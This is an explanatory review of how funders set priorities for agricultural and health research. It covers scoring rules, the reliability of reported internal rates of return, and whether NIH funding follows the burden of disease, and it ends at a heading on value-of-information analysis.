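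The choice of units can reverse a ranking, as Alston and colleagues show with three imaginary programs. Decision makers give a weight of 0.5 to overall efficiency, 0.3 to benefits in a favored region and 0.2 to small farms. The analyst can represent small farms by either of the last two rows.

| Criterion | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit per unit of research cost | 20 | 15 | 10 |
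| Benefit to the favored region | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| Small farms' share of output | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Number of small farmers | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

If the small-farm criterion is measured by share of output, program A comes first with 11.5 points and C comes last with 7.5. If it is measured by number of farmers, C gets about 2,007 points and A only 52, because the farmer counts are much larger than the other numbers. The small-farm criterion then decides the ranking, although it has the lowest weight. Putting the criteria on a common scale does not settle the ranking.

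| Method | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Original numbers, using share of output | A, B, C |
| Original numbers, using number of farmers | C, B, A |
| Each criterion rescaled to add up to 1, using share of output | B, C, A |
| Ranks from 1 to 3 in place of the numbers | B, A, C |

Alston and colleagues suggest a shortened version of the economic surplus calculation:

Index = (adoption × probability of success × yield gain × value of output) / research cost

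The parity rule uses only the value of output and the research cost, so it in effect assumes that the other three quantities, taken together, are the same for every program. To allow for other objectives, the analyst can multiply the index by the share of benefits going to a particular group, such as small farmers. Alston and colleagues would start with all the weight on efficiency, then show decision makers how the ranking changes as other objectives are given more weight.

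Even this index only ranks programs. If rice scores twice as high as wheat, rice should not necessarily get twice the budget, because the index measures benefits at one level of spending and doesn't show how fast returns diminish. It also leaves out how long each program's benefits take to arrive. Alston and colleagues advise against scoring programs at all if a research system cannot produce even a rough version of this index. They think an informal discussion guided by economic reasoning would usually serve such a system better.

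### How far CGIAR followed the results

CGIAR has used these methods mainly to advise donors. In the early 1990s it was a loose association of 40 donors who gave about $250 million a year to 18 institutes. McCalla and Ryan (1992), in *Setting Agricultural Research Priorities*, call CGIAR's study from that period by far the most comprehensive attempt to link quantitative priorities to the allocation of money, and describe its method as a modified form of congruence or scoring, done on a spreadsheet. This is the study whose criteria for production and land overlapped.

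Twenty years later, CGIAR had reorganized its work into 15 research programs under a common strategy. The Independent Science and Partnership Council, which advised CGIAR on science, reported in *Strengthening Strategy and Results Framework through prioritization* (2012) that CGIAR had not systematically set priorities beyond the initial choice of those programs. The council called for guidance on how large each part of the portfolio should be, and expected any new strategy to depend on "a mixture of analytical, economic and political stances."

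The clearest evidence that priority-setting analysis influences funding comes from within a single program, on roots, tubers and bananas. According to *Prioritizing international agricultural research investments*, the analysis shaped the program's choice of research and was critical to its continued funding in a second phase. People involved in the exercise wrote that account, so it may overstate the effect. It also describes using analysis to justify one program's budget, rather than to set that budget by comparing the program with others.

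Donors have continued to commission estimates at the program level. In 2017–2018, the American, British, German and Australian development agencies and the Gates Foundation launched Crops to End Hunger, an initiative to modernize public plant breeding in poorer countries. The U.S. Agency for International Development requested the study by Wiebe and colleagues to inform the initiative, and later helped pay for the study by Fuglie and colleagues. Both studies offer guidance, but neither reports that donors adopted its shares. Barrett (2021) writes in *Foresight and trade-off analyses* that many organizations use such tools inadequately or not at all.

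It is unclear whether any formula influenced the budget of CGIAR's current portfolio. The way donors provide money makes a formula harder to apply. A parity rule can divide a common fund, but when each donor chooses its own projects, a program's budget is the sum of those choices. The Food Security Leadership Council and Crawford Fund, in *Driving Strategic Investments in International Agricultural Research* (2026), urge donors to make long-term strategic investments "rather than short-term projects."

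## How far can the reported returns to agricultural research be trusted?

By the late 1990s, many economists cited returns of 40% to 60% a year as normal for agricultural research. Alston, Marra and colleagues (2000), in *Research returns redux*, checked this belief against the literature since the 1950s. They collected 1,821 estimates from 289 studies, nearly all of them internal rates of return (IRRs). After they dropped outliers and incomplete records, the remaining 1,128 estimates averaged 65% a year, with a median of 42%.

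They concluded that such averages "reveal little meaningful information," because the studies had measured different things in different ways. *A Meta-Analysis of Rates of Return to Agricultural R&D* (Alston, Chan-Kang and colleagues, 2000), the longer report on the same survey, adds that the published estimates ranged from −100% to over 700,000%, and only 21% of them fell between 40% and 60%. A dollar earning 700,000% a year would grow in four years to about 80 times the world's economic output in 1997.

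To find out why the estimates differed so much, the economists ran a regression relating each one to features of the research and of the study. The table shows some of the results, in percentage points a year, with the other features held constant.

| Feature of the estimate | Difference in reported return |
|---|---|
| Covers a whole program, not a single project | −41 |
| Covers a whole research institution, not a single project | −69 |
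| Made after the research, not before it | +18 |
| Made by people evaluating their own research | −22 |
| Published in a refereed journal | −16 |
| Each extra year assumed before benefits begin | −4.6 |
| Marginal return, not average | +7 (not statistically significant) |
| Concerns natural resources, not agriculture as a whole | −95 |

Together, the features explained 35% of the variation. Much of the rest may reflect real differences in returns, since some research succeeds and some fails. But a funder reading a single study can't easily tell whether a high return is due to a good program or to a method that produces high estimates.

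Rao and colleagues later worked with a larger collection of 492 studies, whose 2,627 IRRs had a median of 37.5%. They argue that even a correctly calculated IRR is a misleading measure of the returns to research.

### The trouble with the IRR

A project that costs $100 now and produces $40 of benefits a year for 30 years has an IRR of 40%. Its benefits add up to $1,200. If the $100 grew by 40% a year, as most people would take the IRR to mean, it would become $2.4 million after 30 years. The project could match that only if farmers and consumers reinvested each year's $40 at 40% as well, which hardly anyone can do. Griliches had the same objection to the IRR for hybrid corn.

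The modified internal rate of return (MIRR) uses a more realistic reinvestment rate. If the beneficiaries earn 10% on each year's $40, they have about $6,580 after 30 years. A bank account would have to pay 15% a year to turn $100 into that much, so the project's MIRR is 15%.

The MIRR follows directly from the benefit-cost ratio (BCR). Carried forward T years at an interest rate r, the benefits from $1 of costs are worth BCR × (1 + r)ᵀ. The yearly growth rate that turns $1 into this amount is:

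MIRR = (1 + r) × BCR^(1/T) − 1

Rao and colleagues estimated BCRs for 2,126 of the evaluations at a 10% discount rate and found a median of 5.4. Over 30 years, roughly the average project life, this gives a median MIRR of 1.10 × 5.4^(1/30) − 1, or 16.4%, which is less than half the median IRR.

The 16.4% figure depends heavily on the assumed interest rate.

| Assumed rate | Median BCR | Median MIRR |
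|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.2 | 12.6% |
| 10% | 5.4 | 16.4% |
| 15% | 3.9 | 20.3% |
| 20% | 3.1 | 24.6% |

A higher assumed rate lowers the benefit-cost ratio (BCR) but raises the modified internal rate of return (MIRR). The MIRR rises because more of the growth comes from reinvestment, so it is useful only when reported with the rate used to calculate it. At a rate of 10%, the typical project returns 6.4 percentage points a year more than the alternative investment.

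The BCRs are also less precise than they appear. Only 412 evaluations reported both a BCR and an IRR. For the other 1,714, Rao and colleagues predicted the BCR from the IRR and the timing of costs and benefits, using a regression fitted to the 412.

The choice of measure matters most when a funder compares projects. Suppose two projects each cost $1, and one returns $3 after three years while the other returns $20 after 15 years. The first has the higher IRR (44% against 22%), but the second has the higher BCR at a 10% discount rate (4.8 against 2.3). A funder who ranks by IRR will tend to favor quick, modest successes over slow, large ones.

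Across the 412 evaluations, a project's rank by IRR explained only 26% of the variation in its rank by BCR, and many projects moved more than 100 places between the two rankings. This was partly because the original studies used different discount rates. When Rao and colleagues recalculated every BCR at 10%, the IRR rank explained 68% of the variation, and at 20% it explained 91%. Even at a uniform 10%, the two measures rank crops and regions differently. Rice research has the highest median IRR of any crop group, but maize research has the highest median BCR. Latin America ranks above sub-Saharan Africa by IRR but below it by BCR.

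Hurley, Rao and Pardey (2014), in *Re-examining the Reported Rates of Return to Food and Agricultural Research*, proposed replacing the IRR with the MIRR. Oehmke (2017) defended the IRR in a comment under the same title, replying that it makes no inherent assumption about reinvestment. Oehmke argued that any reinvestment is part of how the analyst describes the project, and that the IRR is the same if the beneficiaries consume their gains. In a rejoinder, also under that title, Hurley, Rao and Pardey (2017) kept to their recommendation, noting that the IRR had been 2.5 to 5 times as large as the MIRR under a wide range of assumptions.

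Oehmke is right about the definition. The $100 project has an IRR of 40% even if farmers spend every dollar they gain. But the 40% is a return only on the money still tied up in the project, an amount that shrinks as benefits arrive, so it can't be compared with 30 years of compound interest. Yet Rao and colleagues recall presentations in which distinguished economists and government officials compared a program's IRR with the returns on their retirement accounts. The IRR is still a sound test of whether a single project is worth its cost, and Rao and colleagues accept it for that purpose.

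### Did policymakers disbelieve the figures?

Growth in public spending on agricultural research has slowed in many countries, especially rich ones, despite decades of studies reporting very high returns. Hurley and colleagues suggested in 2014 that policymakers may have found the figures implausible.

American public agencies spent $4.1 billion on agricultural research in 2000. Hurley, Pardey and Rao (2014) calculate in *Returns to Food and Agricultural R&D Investments Worldwide, 1958-2011* that at the average reported IRR of 67.6%, that spending would be worth $670 billion billion by 2050. This is more than six million times the projected size of the world economy.

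Long before economists calculated IRRs, James Wilson, an early U.S. Secretary of Agriculture, had his staff compare the department's research spending with its benefits. According to a 1929 account that Alston and colleagues reprint, the staff found that each dollar brought the country nearly $1,000 a year. Wilson said no one would believe this and told them to cut the figure to $500. A similar worry about credibility may help explain why researchers who evaluate their own work report lower returns than outsiders do, although they may simply have better data.

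The evidence for the suggestion is thin. Governments may have slowed spending because they disbelieved the estimates, but tighter budgets or a decline in farmers' share of voters could also explain it. To test the idea, researchers would need to ask officials what they made of the estimates, or compare budgets in places where officials received different estimates.

### Evaluating only the successes

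Like the study of hybrid corn, many later evaluations began with a known success. Alston and Pardey (2001), in *Attribution and other problems in assessing the returns to agricultural R&D*, note that some investments in a typical portfolio, perhaps most, yield nothing, while a few yield enough to pay for the rest. If a funder spends $1 million on each of ten projects and only one produces any benefit, worth $50 million, that project has a BCR of 50 and the portfolio has a BCR of 5. A study of the successful project is accurate for that project, but it overstates the return the funder should expect from the next ten.

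The gap between narrow and broad evaluations suggests how large this error may be. In the 2000 survey, estimated returns averaged 105% a year for single projects and 42% for whole programs. After adjusting for other features, Alston and colleagues still found that estimates for programs and institutions were 41 to 69 percentage points lower. They attribute the difference mainly to selection, since a study of an entire institution has to count the failures.

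In the regression, estimates made after the research were also 18 points higher than forecasts, which fits the same explanation. This result is less secure because forecasts had the higher average before any adjustment, at 86% against 59%. It therefore depends on whether the regression adjusted correctly for all the other differences between the two groups.

### Taking credit for other people's work

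A new crop variety usually descends from varieties that other institutions bred. Pardey, Alston and colleagues (2002), in *Assessing and Attributing the Benefits from Varietal Improvement Research*, measured how much this affects the benefits attributed to Embrapa, the public corporation that accounts for more than half of Brazil's spending on agricultural research.

They first estimated what Brazilian harvests of upland rice, beans and soybeans would have been if farmers had kept growing the varieties of an earlier base year. The extra yield from the varieties farmers actually grew was worth $14.8 billion for 1981 to 2003. If Embrapa received all the credit, its benefit-cost ratio would be 78. They then divided the credit according to each variety's family tree, using a geometric rule that gives less weight to more distant ancestors, and allowed for work Embrapa had done jointly with others,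 which reduced the ratio to 16.

Embrapa's share of the credit was thus about a fifth. Dividing credit this way is reasonable, but a funder needs to know Embrapa's counterfactual share, the part of the benefit that would not have happened without its money. That could be smaller than a fifth if other breeders would soon have released similar varieties, or larger if nobody else would have adapted foreign varieties to Brazilian conditions.

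The same problem arises in regressions on past spending. Public and private research budgets tend to rise together, so a study that leaves out private research will attribute some of its effects to public research. Alston and Pardey add that many studies undercount costs by leaving out overheads, the basic research behind an invention, or the extension work that brought it to farmers. Most also treat a dollar of tax revenue as costing the public one dollar, although taxes impose losses beyond the money they raise. If raising $1 costs the public $1.25, a BCR of 5.4 falls to 4.3.

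Estimates of the return on research can be too high or too low when its benefits spread between regions. A study of one state's research will overstate the return if it ignores what the state gained from its neighbors' research, and will understate the benefits to the world if it counts only local farms. Of the publications in the 2000 survey, 88% made no allowance for either effect. The survey found no significant difference in the returns reported by the few that did, but only a handful of estimates counted benefits to other regions. The 2010 study of American states by Alston, Andersen and colleagues gives a better idea of their size. Counting the benefits to other states raised its average BCR by about half.

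A national government can largely ignore how credit is divided among its states, but for a single foundation or research center, the division can determine whether its spending appears to have paid off.

### Cutting the lag short

Regression studies that assume too short a lag between research and its benefits credit recent spending with the results of older work. They also make the benefits appear to arrive sooner, which raises the internal rate of return (IRR) further. Alston, Craig and Pardey (1998) warned in *Dynamics in the Creation and Depreciation of Knowledge* that such studies typically place arbitrary limits on the length and shape of the lag.

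In the 2000 survey, most studies that stated a research lag used one shorter than 20 years. Of 876 estimates with an explicit lag structure, 338 allowed no time between the spending and the first benefits. Alston and colleagues report that regression studies with lags under 15 years found returns 38 points higher than those with longer lags. The difference is closer to 27 points after subtracting the 12-point reduction that their model applies to all short lags.

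In studies that calculate benefits directly from yields and adoption, a short lag has the opposite effect. It lowers the estimated return because it leaves out later benefits without inflating earlier ones. A reader therefore needs to know which method a study used before deciding whether to adjust its estimate up or down.

### Reading an average as a marginal return

In the survey data, marginal returns were no lower than average returns, even though returns diminish and the next dollar should usually produce less than the average dollar. The mean was 64% for the 777 average returns and 65% for the 351 marginal returns. After adjustment, the marginal returns were 7 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

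However, the comparison is weak evidence about diminishing returns because the two groups of estimates come from different studies of different research. A fair test would compare the average and marginal returns of the same program, where the gap can be large. In the model by Roseboom and colleagues, the average return in developed countries was nearly three times the marginal return, so a funder who used the average to justify a budget increase would greatly overestimate the return on the added money.

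### Research whose benefits are hard to measure

Natural resource management research studies ways to farm that conserve soil, water and fertilizer, such as no-till farming, in which farmers leave the soil unplowed and cover it with crop residues. Fuglie and colleagues report that studies have found little evidence of impact from international research of this kind, although research on pest control has a stronger record.

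The broader surveys mainly show that few studies have measured the return on natural resources research. Natural resources had the largest penalty in the 2000 survey, at 95 points. But this penalty rests on 61 estimates, mostly about forestry, where trees take decades to grow, and the unadjusted gap from agriculture as a whole was only 13 points. In the later collection by Rao and colleagues, the median BCR for natural resources was 5.0, close to the overall median of 5.4. That figure comes from only 28 of the 2,126 estimates, and the sample leaves out the worst failures because it excludes IRRs below 7.4%.

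Hurley, Pardey and Rao offer two explanations for the low reported returns. Economists may have missed benefits that nobody buys or sells, such as cleaner rivers, or the returns may really be lower because the benefits take longer to arrive or fewer farmers adopt the results. Fuglie and colleagues note that economists have few credible methods for measuring the impact of this research. Pardey and colleagues could trace the origins of crop varieties because each had a name and a recorded pedigree, but a tilling method can spread from neighbor to neighbor without any such record.

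The two explanations call for opposite decisions. Suppose the measured benefits of the next dollar spent are $2 for resource management and $4 for crop breeding. If both figures are correct, moving $1 million from resource management to breeding gains $2 million. If resource management really returns $6 but studies can detect only $2 of that, the same move loses $2 million. The funder's records will show a $2 million gain in both cases, so later evaluations will not reveal the mistake.

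If the research failed, a funder should cut it, or at least stop paying for new practices until someone has learned why farmers rejected the old ones. If its benefits were hard to measure, the funder should keep the program and pay for better measurement. To find out which is true, the funder can start with adoption, because surveyors can count the farms that use a practice without putting a price on clean water. A practice that few farmers use has probably produced few benefits of any kind. If many use it and studies still find no return, the studies may have missed its benefits.

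Forecasts also depend on assumptions about adoption. When Fuglie and colleagues simulated no-till farming, they assumed that it would raise maize yields from 2.4 to 4.1 tonnes per hectare on the farms that adopted it, and that its use would grow from almost nothing to 35% of the maize and wheat area by 2030. The simulated gains are large, but they depend on farmers taking up the practice, and the record gives little reason to assume that they will.

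Estimates of the return to basic research have a similar problem. Alston and Pardey's 2001 tabulation gives a median of 61% from 30 estimates, while the one by Hurley, Pardey and Rao gives 30% from 16. Hurley and his coauthors find it more plausible that economists have trouble tracing the benefits of basic research than that its returns are low. Conventional estimates may also leave out the benefits of disease prevention, food safety and maintenance research, which keeps yields from falling as pests evolve.

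A funder who rewards only documented success will gradually move money away from all these fields. With smaller budgets, they will produce fewer results to evaluate, so their record will look even weaker when the funder next reviews it.

### What survives the corrections

Replacing the internal rate of return with the modified internal rate of return lowers the reported returns sharply but leaves most of them attractive. Hurley, Rao and Pardey's 2014 recalculation reduced the median from 39% to 9.8% a year, which they still considered high enough to question the cutbacks in public research. In the later collection, three-quarters of the evaluations had a benefit-cost ratio of at least 2.9 at a 10% discount rate.

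These recalculations change only the measure of return, so they keep any errors the original studies made in choosing which projects to evaluate, whose work to credit and how long a lag to assume. If the typical study overstated its institution's share of the credit as much as the uncorrected Embrapa figure does, the median BCR would fall from 5.4 to 1.1, and many institutions would barely have broken even at a 10% discount rate. Applying that correction to every study would be harsh, because studies of whole national systems have less credit to misattribute. Shifting credit from one institution to other researchers also doesn't reduce the return on research as a whole.

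The 2010 study of American states avoids several of these errors because it covered the whole public system, including failures, and allowed for long lags and benefits to other states. Its IRRs of 9% to 10% are far below the 65% average in the 2000 survey, but they are still good returns. The study may credit public research with some benefits that came from private companies, and it covers only one rich country.

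Returns also show no clear sign of having fallen over time. The 2000 survey found no decline after adjusting for other features, and Hurley, Pardey and Rao found a flat trend when they arranged the estimates by the year the research began. This is consistent with diminishing returns, which apply to extra spending at a given time, because new scientific methods can create good projects as researchers use up the old ones.

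A government can reasonably conclude from this literature that agricultural research as a whole has been worth its cost, but the evidence is a much weaker guide to dividing a budget. Differences between crops are small compared with the spread of estimates within each crop, and which crop ranks first depends on the measure. To decide whether the next million dollars should go to rice, maize or soil conservation, a government will need forecasts for those particular programs.

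## Does health research money follow the burden of disease, and should it?

In health research, the counterpart of a crop's yearly value is a disease's burden, which analysts usually count in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). For a given year and country, they add the years of life lost to early deaths, measured against life expectancy, and the years people lived with the disease, weighted by its severity. In North America in 2004, ischemic heart disease accounted for about 3.0 million DALYs, of which 2.7 million came from early deaths. Depression accounted for 4.6 million. Almost all of these came from disability, partly because the World Health Organization's figures count suicides as injuries, so a funder who looked only at deaths would miss most of depression's burden.

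To compare burden with spending, researchers choose a set of diseases, find out what a funder spends on each, and regress spending on DALYs to see how much of the variation they explain. If spending followed burden exactly, DALYs would explain all of it.

### Comparisons at the National Institutes of Health

Researchers have made this comparison most often for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US agency for medical research and the world's largest public funder of it. Gross, Anderson and Powe published the landmark study in 1999, after complaints in Congress that the agency's spending did not reflect the burden of disease. They compared NIH spending on 29 common conditions in 1996 with the burden of those conditions in 1994. Funding was unrelated to the number of people who had a condition and only weakly related to the number of deaths it caused. It was most closely related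 to DALYs, which explained 39% of the variation in funding.

*NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011) repeated the test using 2006 spending and 2004 burden. This time DALYs explained 33% of the variation in funding. In both studies, AIDS received far more than its burden predicted, and depression had the largest shortfall. The table shows the three largest gaps in each direction in 2006, in millions of dollars. The last column shows what each disease would receive if the same $11.9 billion were divided strictly in proportion to DALYs, at about $434 per DALY.

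| Condition | DALYs (thousands) | Actual funding | Regression's prediction | Strict parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 583 | 2,902 | 428 | 253 |
| Diabetes | 1,473 | 1,038 | 648 | 639 |
| Conditions around birth | 793 | 789 | 492 | 344 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) | 1,647 | 67 | 680 | 714 |
| Injuries | 4,484 | 355 | 1,046 | 1,945 |
| Depression | 4,564 | 335 | 1,054 | 1,979 |

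The regression describes how NIH tends to spend its money, which is not in proportion to disease burden. A disease with twice the burden of another typically received only 37% more funding. Depression received $719 million less than it would have under NIH's usual pattern, and more than $1.6 billion less than a proportional share.

Using worldwide burden instead of American burden did not improve the fit. Adding the income of charities devoted to each disease raised the share of variation explained to 41%. Lobbying may account for the increase, although charities and Congress could both be responding to the same public concern.

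Past NIH budgets predict current ones far better than disease burden does. Ballreich, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*, studied 46 diseases and found that burden in 2019 explained 29% of the variation in that year's funding, while funding in 2008 explained 88%. Once they accounted for 2008 funding, burden had no statistically significant effect. Between 2008 and 2019, drug use disorders' share of the national burden rose by 58%, but their funding rose by only 25%. Funding for Alzheimer's disease and other dementias more than quadrupled, although their share of the burden rose by just 4%. Agricultural budgets based on precedence are similarly slow to change.

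Carter and Gevorkian (2024), in *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease burdens*, report an even weaker link. In 2019, none of their five measures of burden explained more than about 5% of the variation in funding among 26 conditions, even with HIV/AIDS excluded. Much of the disagreement with the earlier studies probably arises because Carter and Gevorkian compared raw percentages, whereas the earlier studies used logarithms, which keep a few very large budgets from dominating the result. Diseases with a greater burden tend to get more money, but funding is far from proportional to burden.

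The National Academies' *Aligning Investments in Therapeutic Development with Therapeutic Need* (2025) is the newest broad comparison of funding and burden, covering 59 disease areas in 2021. Relative to their burden, ischemic heart disease, COPD, low back pain and headache disorders received little funding, while HIV/AIDS, dementia and birth defects received a lot. NIH's public table, *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2026), now lists burden data beside spending, so readers can check such gaps themselves.

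### The case for matching money to burden

The philosopher Philip Kitcher has defended a "fair-share principle," which says that, tractability aside, each disease's share of research should equal its share of the suffering that all diseases cause. This is the parity rule with suffering in place of crop values. Wang (2026), in *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research*, traces Kitcher's interest in the principle to the "10/90 gap." This complaint, which became well known in the 1990s, was that less than 10% of the world's health research money went to the conditions responsible for 90% of the burden, and that the neglected conditions were mainly those of poor countries.

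Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025) note in *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden, and impact of US public funding withdrawal* that the evidence behind the exact figures is disputed, but their own study supports the general complaint. They matched 8.6 million research papers from 1999 to 2021 to diseases and found that diseases concentrated in research-intensive regions got more than their share of attention.

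The mismatch shrank by about half between 1999 and 2019 because infectious diseases became less common in the places that suffered most from them, not because scientists changed what they studied. When the researchers held each disease's share of papers at its 1999 level and let only the burden change, the mismatch shrank just as much. Research had not adjusted even after ten years, though it can move quickly in an emergency. COVID-19 raised the share of papers on respiratory infections and tuberculosis from 3% in 2019 to at least 12% in 2020 and 2021.

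Even a crude burden formula could improve research budgets if they would otherwise follow past budgets and effective lobbying. Gillum and colleagues argue that Congress and the public can reasonably expect a clear rationale for NIH spending, and that special interests may exploit the lack of one. Wang criticizes the fair-share principle at length but still thinks it would probably make funding more equitable as a starting point for deliberation, though only if the burden estimates also count the social causes of ill health.

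### What burden leaves out

DALYs help answer Ruttan's question about what an advance would be worth, but they don't measure whether research can produce one. Suppose disease A causes 4 million DALYs a year and disease B causes 1 million, and a treatment would remove a fifth of either burden. If an extra $10 million raises the chance of finding that treatment by 0.1 percentage points for A and by 1 point for B, it would avert an expected 800 DALYs a year if spent on A and 2,000 if spent on B. Funding in proportion to burden would still give A four times as much money as B.

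NIH's defenders often cite differences in scientific opportunity between diseases, and *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding in the United States* lists opportunity among the agency's criteria, along with public health needs and the balance of its portfolio. Ballreich and colleagues doubt that opportunity explains the budgets, because they find it hard to believe that the same diseases stayed the most promising for 11 years or longer. Their argument weakens the defense of current spending, but it doesn't show that funding should be proportional to disease burden, since opportunities may differ greatly between diseases even if NIH fails to follow them.

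A disease can also remain a large burden after research has found ways to prevent it. Much lung disease comes from smoking, and there are proven ways to reduce smoking, so a health department might prevent more lung disease by using them than a laboratory could by studying the lungs. American drug and medical companies also fund research, and in 2006 they spent 1.6 times as much on it as NIH did. A condition that NIH appears to neglect may therefore have plenty of private money, but few figures show how companies divided their spending among diseases.

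Wang adds two objections about fairness. In 2019, back and neck pain caused 3.4% of the world's DALYs, and malaria and tuberculosis together caused 3.8%. Under parity, the two pairs would receive almost equal research funding, even though only malaria and tuberculosis kill people. Burden statistics also attribute lost health to diseases rather than to underlying social causes such as poverty, so a budget based on them tends to favor biomedical research over public health research.

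### What an extra $10 million of NIH funding produces

Choosing between diseases therefore requires evidence on returns, and simple comparisons can mislead. If NIH funds fields that are already about to succeed, the money will look productive even when it changes nothing. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by using a quirk in the agency's rules.

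Committees of scientists score grant applications, and each committee covers a field such as cell signaling. The institutes that fund the grants mostly cover diseases, such as cancer. Each institute ranks its applications by how well they placed within the committee that scored them, then funds them in that order until its budget runs out. Near the cutoff, whether an application gets funded depends partly on which other applications its committee scored.

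Azoulay and colleagues looked at the 25 applications on either side of each cutoff and assumed that half of a research area's applications in that range would be funded. Suppose cancer cell signaling has five applications near the cutoff, each asking for $2 million. Its expected funding from them is $5 million. If only two succeed, it receives $4 million, and the $1 million shortfall is largely bad luck. They adjusted for the applications' scores and checked that an area's luck in one year did not predict its luck in the years before or after. They then tested whether areas that received more than expected later produced more patents.

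To count the patents, they traced 153,076 grants from 1980 to 2005 to the papers that acknowledged them, and then to company patents that cited those papers or closely related ones. Including related papers let them test whether NIH money had merely replaced company money, in which case the total number of patents would not have risen.

The number of patents rose by 2.7 for each extra $10 million in funding, or about one patent for every two or three grants. The margin of error is wide, from roughly zero to 5.3. A simpler regression that did not use the windfalls gave a much more precise estimate of 3.2. Unlike most reported returns to agricultural research, the 2.7 estimate is of a marginal return, and there is good reason to treat it as causal.

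The weakest assumption is in how the researchers value the patents. An extra $10 million in NIH funding produced 0.054 patents on approved drugs. Each such drug had about eight patents and averaged $3.47 billion in lifetime sales. If the eight patents share credit equally, each NIH dollar led to $2.34 in sales. If every patent was essential to its drug, the figure is eight times as high. Sales are also a poor measure of health, and they include money companies need to cover their own costs. Azoulay and colleagues decline to report a rate of return.

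Patents are an even weaker guide for comparing research on different diseases. About 15 years after funding, over 60% of grants from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had produced research that a patent cited, compared with 20% of grants from the National Institute of Mental Health. Azoulay and colleagues warn against reading this as a difference in effectiveness, because innovation is easier in some disease areas than in others and the institutes fund different types of research.

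### What past medical research earned in Britain

The British series "Medical Research: What's it worth?" valued the health gains from specific treatments. Earlier studies had taken the whole improvement in a population's health and assumed that a fixed share of it was due to research. That share was about a third in an American study and half in several Australian ones, according to *Estimating the returns to UK publicly funded cancer-related research* (Glover, Buxton and colleagues, 2014). Pollitt, who worked on the British series, says the team started from treatments because there was little evidence for such assumptions.

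For cancer, the researchers estimated how many people received each important treatment or preventive measure between 1991 and 2010, and how many quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) they gained. The total was 5.9 million QALYs, each equivalent to one year of life in full health. The researchers valued each QALY at £25,000 and subtracted the health service's costs, which left a net benefit of £124 billion. They credited 17% of this benefit to British research and compared that amount with public and charitable spending 15 years earlier.

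*Estimating the returns to United Kingdom publicly funded musculoskeletal disease research* (Glover, Montague and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to arthritis, back pain and related conditions.

| | Heart disease (2008 study) | Cancer (2014) | Musculoskeletal disease (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of benefit credited to UK research | 17% | 17% | 30% |
| Lag between research and benefit | 17 years | 15 years | 16 years |
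| Internal rate of return (IRR) from health gains | 9% | 10% | 7% |

The amount of credit given to research is the weakest assumption here. The heart disease study based its 17% figure on how often British clinical guidelines cited British work, but a citation does not show that doctors would have lacked the treatment without the cited work. The cancer result also depends on crediting medical research with the decline in smoking. Without the gains from less smoking, the return falls from 10% to 2.4%.

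The series' best-known figure is larger. King's College London's *Medical research: What's it worth?* reports that each £1 spent on medical research returns about 25p every year, forever. Health gains make up less than half of that return. Martin Buxton, one of the researchers, is quoted in Medical Xpress (2018) explaining that the total for musculoskeletal research combines the health gain with 15p to 18p in benefits to the wider economy.

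The economic part of the return comes from *Quantifying the economic impact of government and charity funding of medical research on private research and development funding* (Sussex and colleagues, 2016), which explains that public research probably affects the economy mainly through private companies. The paper linked each public £1 to an extra £0.83 to £1.07 of private research spending, according to the review *The impact generated by publicly and charity-funded research in the United Kingdom*. This estimate holds only if the public money caused the private spending. The economic benefit based on it replaced a much higher figure from the 2008 study, which put the benefit at 30p and the total return on heart research at 39p.

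These figures support past spending on medical research in general, but they are of little use for dividing a budget between diseases. They are average returns, the economic part is not specific to any disease, and the health returns vary less between diseases than they do with one assumption about smoking. The figures also provide no evidence that neglected diseases offer better returns. Musculoskeletal conditions cause about 9% of Britain's disease burden and receive about 3% of its research money, while cancer accounts for about 20% of each. Yet the estimated return was higher for cancer, unless the gains from reduced smoking are excluded.

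### Research results that cross disease lines

Azoulay and colleagues also sorted the patents by disease, assigning each to the NIH institute that had funded the largest number of its cited papers. An extra $10 million for one disease area produced about 1.4 patents in that area and 2.2 in others. (They estimated these figures separately, so the two do not add up to 2.7.) For example, the National Cancer Institute might fund a study of cell division in frog embryos that later helps scientists working on tissue regeneration.

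Such spillovers distort any evaluation that credits a disease's gains to that disease's own budget. Suppose programs A and B each spend $10 million.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to patients with disease A | $8 million | $1 million |
| Benefit to patients with disease B | $12 million | $15 million |
| Total benefit of the program | $20 million | $16 million |
| Actual benefit-cost ratio | 2.0 | 1.6 |
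| Ratio if each disease's gains go to its own program | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Patients with disease B gain $27 million, so an evaluator who looks only at them will conclude that program B is excellent. Program A appears to lose money, although it produced $12 million of those gains. Suppose a funder closed A and gave its $10 million to B, where it earned the same return as B's present budget. Patients with disease B would gain $3 million, but patients with disease A would lose $7 million, reducing the total benefit by $4 million. The equal-margins rule still applies, but each program's marginal return has to include its effects on every disease.

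The error would matter less if all programs spread their benefits in the same way, because it would then change the size of the estimated returns more than their order. Azoulay and colleagues measured only an average across NIH, so their result does not show which programs benefit others most. To find out, a funder would have to trace each program's citations separately.

Spillovers also weaken the claim that a disease is overfunded. Carter and Gevorkian point out that HIV research helped lead to treatments for hepatitis C and discoveries about the immune system, so part of the AIDS budget has served other patients. Basic science makes up about 55% of NIH spending, according to Gillum and colleagues, and analysts struggle to assign much of it to any one disease. Moving money from AIDS to depression may gain less than the gap in dollars per DALY suggests, because it would also give up some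 benefits to patients with other diseases.

A funder could limit the problem by applying burden shares to only part of the budget. The philosopher Joseph Millum, whose work Wang discusses, intends his version of the proportional rule only for money already set aside for particular diseases. The funder could then judge basic research by its results across all diseases. But it would still have to decide how much to set aside for each purpose, and burden figures cannot determine that amount.

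## How do health economists put a value on a study before it is run?

Many medical trials test treatments that doctors can already prescribe, so patients benefit only if the results change what doctors do. Value of information (VOI) analysis estimates that benefit as the expected gain from making a decision with new information rather than without it. Funders can use it to judge a single proposed trial in advance, which they cannot do from a disease's burden or the average return on past medical research.

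### Four measures of a study's value

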